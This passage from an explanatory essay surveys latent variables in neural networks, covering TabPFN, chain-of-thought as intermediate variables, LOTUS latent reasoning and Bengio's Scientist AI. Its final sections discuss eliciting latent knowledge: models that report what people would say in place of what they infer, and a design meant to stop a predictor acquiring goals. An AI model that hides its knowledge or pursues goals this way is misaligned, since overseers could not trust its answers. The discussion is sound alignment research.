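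It is also unclear whether the codes themselves help. The training loss differed by only about 0.01, out of about 1.8, across allowances from 1/4 of a bit to 2 bits. If the codes gave the network much information about the text, the loss should have varied more. Fleuret doesn't report a run with the extra layer and an allowance of zero, which would be a useful control. He also doesn't show what the codes represent in ordinary text.

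In other designs, the code holds most of the information in the text. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) and *TextLDM* (2026) describe an autoencoder for text and a second network that learns to generate the autoencoder's codes. The second network in effect learns the prior, which Fleuret fixed as uniform.

### The right latent variable without better predictions

An engineer can also force a network to summarise its evidence before making a prediction. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) did this with small transformers in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, using tasks whose latent variables they knew. In one task, the prompt lists example pairs of an input x and an output y, where y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The weights are the latent variable and change with every prompt. The network has to predict y for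 a new x.

An ordinary transformer can compare the new x with the examples directly and predict something close to the outputs of the most similar ones. This shortcut works badly if the new x is unlike all the examples. In the altered design, one network compresses the examples into a short vector, and a second network receives only that vector and the new x. This design did no better on unfamiliar inputs, contrary to what Mittal and colleagues expected. On familiar inputs, all the networks did well, and the ordinary ones usually did slightly better. When the inputs were three times as spread out as in training, both designs failed at predicting numbers, though the ordinary one failed slightly less badly. The two did about equally well on tasks that involved classifying inputs or handling new combinations of familiar rules.

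The altered design had learned the right latent variables. In most tasks, a linear probe could read them from the short vector, and editing the vector changed the predictions as expected. A similar search for editable activations in the ordinary transformers failed. The altered design's weakness was its second network, which hadn't learned the correct rule for using the latent variable. Suppose y is 3 times x, and the network was trained only on values of x between −2 and 2. It may have learned a curve that matches multiplication over that range and flattens out beyond it. Then, even with the correct weight of 3, it won't predict 18 when x is 6. When Mittal and colleagues replaced the second network with the true formula, the design handled unfamiliar inputs well in most tasks.

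I think this is the most important qualification to the argument from statistics. Statisticians who use a latent variable also write down how the observations depend on it, as in the formula that links a student's ability to their answers. A network has to learn this dependence, and if it learns it only for familiar cases, a correct latent variable is little help in unfamiliar ones. The experiments used small networks trained from scratch, though, so language models may do better.

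### Tables without a designed latent variable

Some of the best predictors for tables of data have no latent variables built into the network. A table might list patients' ages, test results and diagnoses, with some diagnoses missing. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes how developers train a *prior-data fitted network* to fill such gaps. A program draws a process at random from a prior, uses it to generate an artificial table, and hides some of the answers. Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the hidden answers. After millions of tables, the network's forecasts approximate the posterior predictive distribution, much as a transformer trained on coins with random biases comes to match Laplace's rule.

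The latent variable here is the process that produced each table. It appears only in the program that generates the training data, and the network never has to output it. *TabClustPFN* (2026) points out that this also avoids intractable integrals.

In *TabPFN-3* (2026), the company Prior Labs describes a network of this kind with fewer than 60 million parameters, trained entirely on artificial tables, each generated from a random diagram of causes and effects. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real data sets, the network won more than 80% of its comparisons with tuned gradient-boosted trees, which had been the standard method for decades. It also won 56% of its comparisons with a combination of models that took four hours to tune. It can handle tables of a million rows, up from a thousand in the first version. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) counts the TabPFN family and its rival TabICL as the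 current frontier. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) mentions a newer model, TabFM, that performs better than TabICL but needs more computation.

TabPFN-3's last step in classifying a new row is to average the labels of the rows in the table, with more weight on similar rows. This is close to the shortcut that Mittal and colleagues tried to prevent. The latent variables still help the developers. When an earlier version predicted badly on rapidly oscillating data, Prior Labs fixed it by improving how its artificial processes generate oscillations.

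Sequence predictors can also work without a designed latent variable. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences from a process with two parts, using a new secret encoding for each sequence. Over 1,024 predictions, not knowing the encoding adds 27.5 bits to an ideal Bayesian's log loss. Two-layer transformers lost more than 100 bits on top of that, but eight-layer ones trained for longer lost only 8 to 10.

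### Reasoning steps as intermediate variables

A language model can also supply its own intermediate variables by writing them down. Suppose it has read about how rain affects football pitches and about how the state of the pitch affects matches, but never about rain and matches together. Rain waterlogs the pitch with probability 0.9. The referee calls off the match with probability 0.8 if the pitch is waterlogged and 0.05 if it isn't. The probability that rain leads to a cancelled match is then

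0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725

A model that answers directly may rely on how often matches are cancelled in general. If it first infers the state of the pitch, it can combine two things it has learned well.

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue that this is why written reasoning helps. They prove it for a chain of variables when the training data show only neighbouring pairs. An idealised learner gives even odds when it predicts one variable directly from a distant one, because the data never show the two together, but it gets closer to the truth by working along the chain.

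They then trained small transformers on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influence one another. Each training text gave the values of a few closely connected variables, and no text included both members of certain strongly related pairs. The researchers asked the transformers for the probability of one member of such a pair given the other. The transformers were much more accurate when they first generated values for other variables, with the answers averaged over ten attempts. They did as well when they chose these variables themselves as when the researchers chose ideal ones, but irrelevant variables didn't help.

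How much the steps helped depended on the training texts. They made little difference when each text listed nearly all the variables, and accuracy stayed poor when the texts grouped variables that had little influence on each other. Direct answers were already almost perfect for pairs that had appeared together in local texts. So steps help when a question connects things that the training texts rarely mention together, as long as the texts cover the links between them. Under those conditions, steps also reduce the data needed, since direct prediction from complete texts, including the relevant pairs, took over three times as much training to reach the same accuracy.

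A single written chain of reasoning fixes the intermediate variable at one value instead of marginalising over it. A model that writes "the pitch will be waterlogged" will put the chance of cancellation at 0.8, and one that writes the opposite will put it at 0.05. Only averaging over many chains gives 0.725. This may partly explain why Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probability for the same case varied so much with the reasoning before it.

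Prystawski and colleagues explain only one benefit of written steps, which also give a transformer more computation. Their experiments don't include models trained specifically to reason.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Written reasoning is slow because the model produces it one token at a time. In *latent reasoning*, the intermediate steps stay in hidden vectors. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes a system called LOTUS that reserves 150 positions between the question and the answer, enough for six steps of 25 tokens. LOTUS processes all these positions at once, then feeds the resulting vectors back in, repeating this several times. It is trained to predict each token of a correct written solution from the final vector at the matching position, and to answer correctly from these vectors.

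With Llama 3.2 3B, LOTUS answered 70.0% of GSM8K questions correctly. The same model scored 71.5% with written steps and 38.3% with no steps. LOTUS's latent reasoning ran 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning. Earlier latent methods had matched written reasoning in the much smaller GPT-2, but the best of those in the main comparison scored 62.3% at this size. When Fan and colleagues trained LOTUS on the answers alone, without the written steps, it scored 63.3%.

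These vectors are not random latent variables, but a fixed vector can still describe uncertainty, as a belief state does. When Fan and colleagues converted LOTUS's vectors into token probabilities, the most probable token matched the written solution 71% of the time. Valid steps from alternative solutions also received higher probability than unrelated numbers.

Feeding hidden vectors back into a model creates a risk that ordinary training doesn't measure. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves that a model can predict the next token perfectly and still predict its own future hidden states poorly. Suppose the hidden state has two parts. One contains everything needed to predict the next token. The other is a number that doesn't affect the output, and each new token changes it unpredictably, with an average squared change of 1. If the model runs ahead without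 seeing new tokens, its best guess is that this number stays the same. After eight steps, the average squared error is 8, even though the next-token predictions were perfect throughout. Predicting the hidden state well doesn't guarantee good token predictions either, since a state that never changes is perfectly predictable but contains no information about the text.

Hong's result is purely theoretical. In this construction, the drift is harmless because the output never uses the drifting number, and it would matter only if a later computation did. The LOTUS result is slightly reassuring, since running the model for seven rounds instead of the six used in training lowered its accuracy only from 70.0% to 69.3%. Still, a good next-token loss is not a substitute for this kind of test.

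### Latent variables stated as sentences

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio proposes a system whose latent variables are claims in plain language. It is a partial solution to a problem that Paul Christiano and collaborators called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose a model, in predicting patients' test results, keeps track of a disease that nobody has diagnosed. We would like to ask it who has the disease, but we don't know the right answers to train it on. If we train it on doctors' diagnoses instead, it may learn to predict what a doctor would say.

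In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a design they call Scientist AI. Its main component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a given statement is true. Before training, another program would sort the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the results of running code would count as facts. Almost everything else would become a record that a particular person or publication made a claim, and whether that claim is true would be a latent variable.

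Suppose a website says that a drug works. Before reading this, the Predictor gives the drug a 30% chance of working. The website would make this claim with probability 0.9 if the drug worked and 0.6 if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the drug works rises only to 0.27/0.69, or 39%. A language model imitating the website would say that the drug works.

For harder questions, a component called the Explainer would propose relevant statements, such as the outline of a proof, and the Predictor would average its answer over them. This averaging marginalises over a latent variable whose values are sentences, which people could also read as an explanation of the answer.

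The design is also meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. Training would reward it for matching a fixed set of data, never for the effects of its answers. A surrounding program would also use the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would make harm more likely. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by Bengio's non-profit LawZero, gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm, so the program withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if certain assumptions hold, including that dangerous Predictors are rare among all possible ones.

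Bengio says that this doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the Predictor could have learned something and still give an uncertain answer. He argues that its confident answers would become trustworthy as data and computation grow. That would be enough for a cautious user, who could treat an uncertain answer as a reason not to act.

Much of this remains untested, and LawZero says the assumptions need empirical stress-testing. Bengio and colleagues list what the program that sorts the data must achieve, but don't provide an algorithm for it. They also aim to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which can be wrong if the data or the prior are poor, and a good approximation may take too much computation.

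The hardest step is generalising from checkable claims to uncheckable ones. Every record marked as a fact is something that somebody could verify, so the Predictor might learn "true and verifiable" instead of "true", as Levinstein and Herrmann warned about truth probes. Bengio replies that a model that understands the words in many checked statements should also understand them in new ones. The Predictor would also have to use unverified claims to explain the data, for instance by treating the truth of a claim as one possible reason somebody made it. This would give the claims some connection to evidence, but a different interpretation of a sentence might explain the same data equally well.

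When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said the meanings of the latent variables might drift. He suggested checking them against how an ordinary language model interprets the same sentences. This check could catch a word whose meaning had changed, but it couldn't show whether the Predictor's answer about an undiagnosed disease reflects everything it has inferred about the patient.
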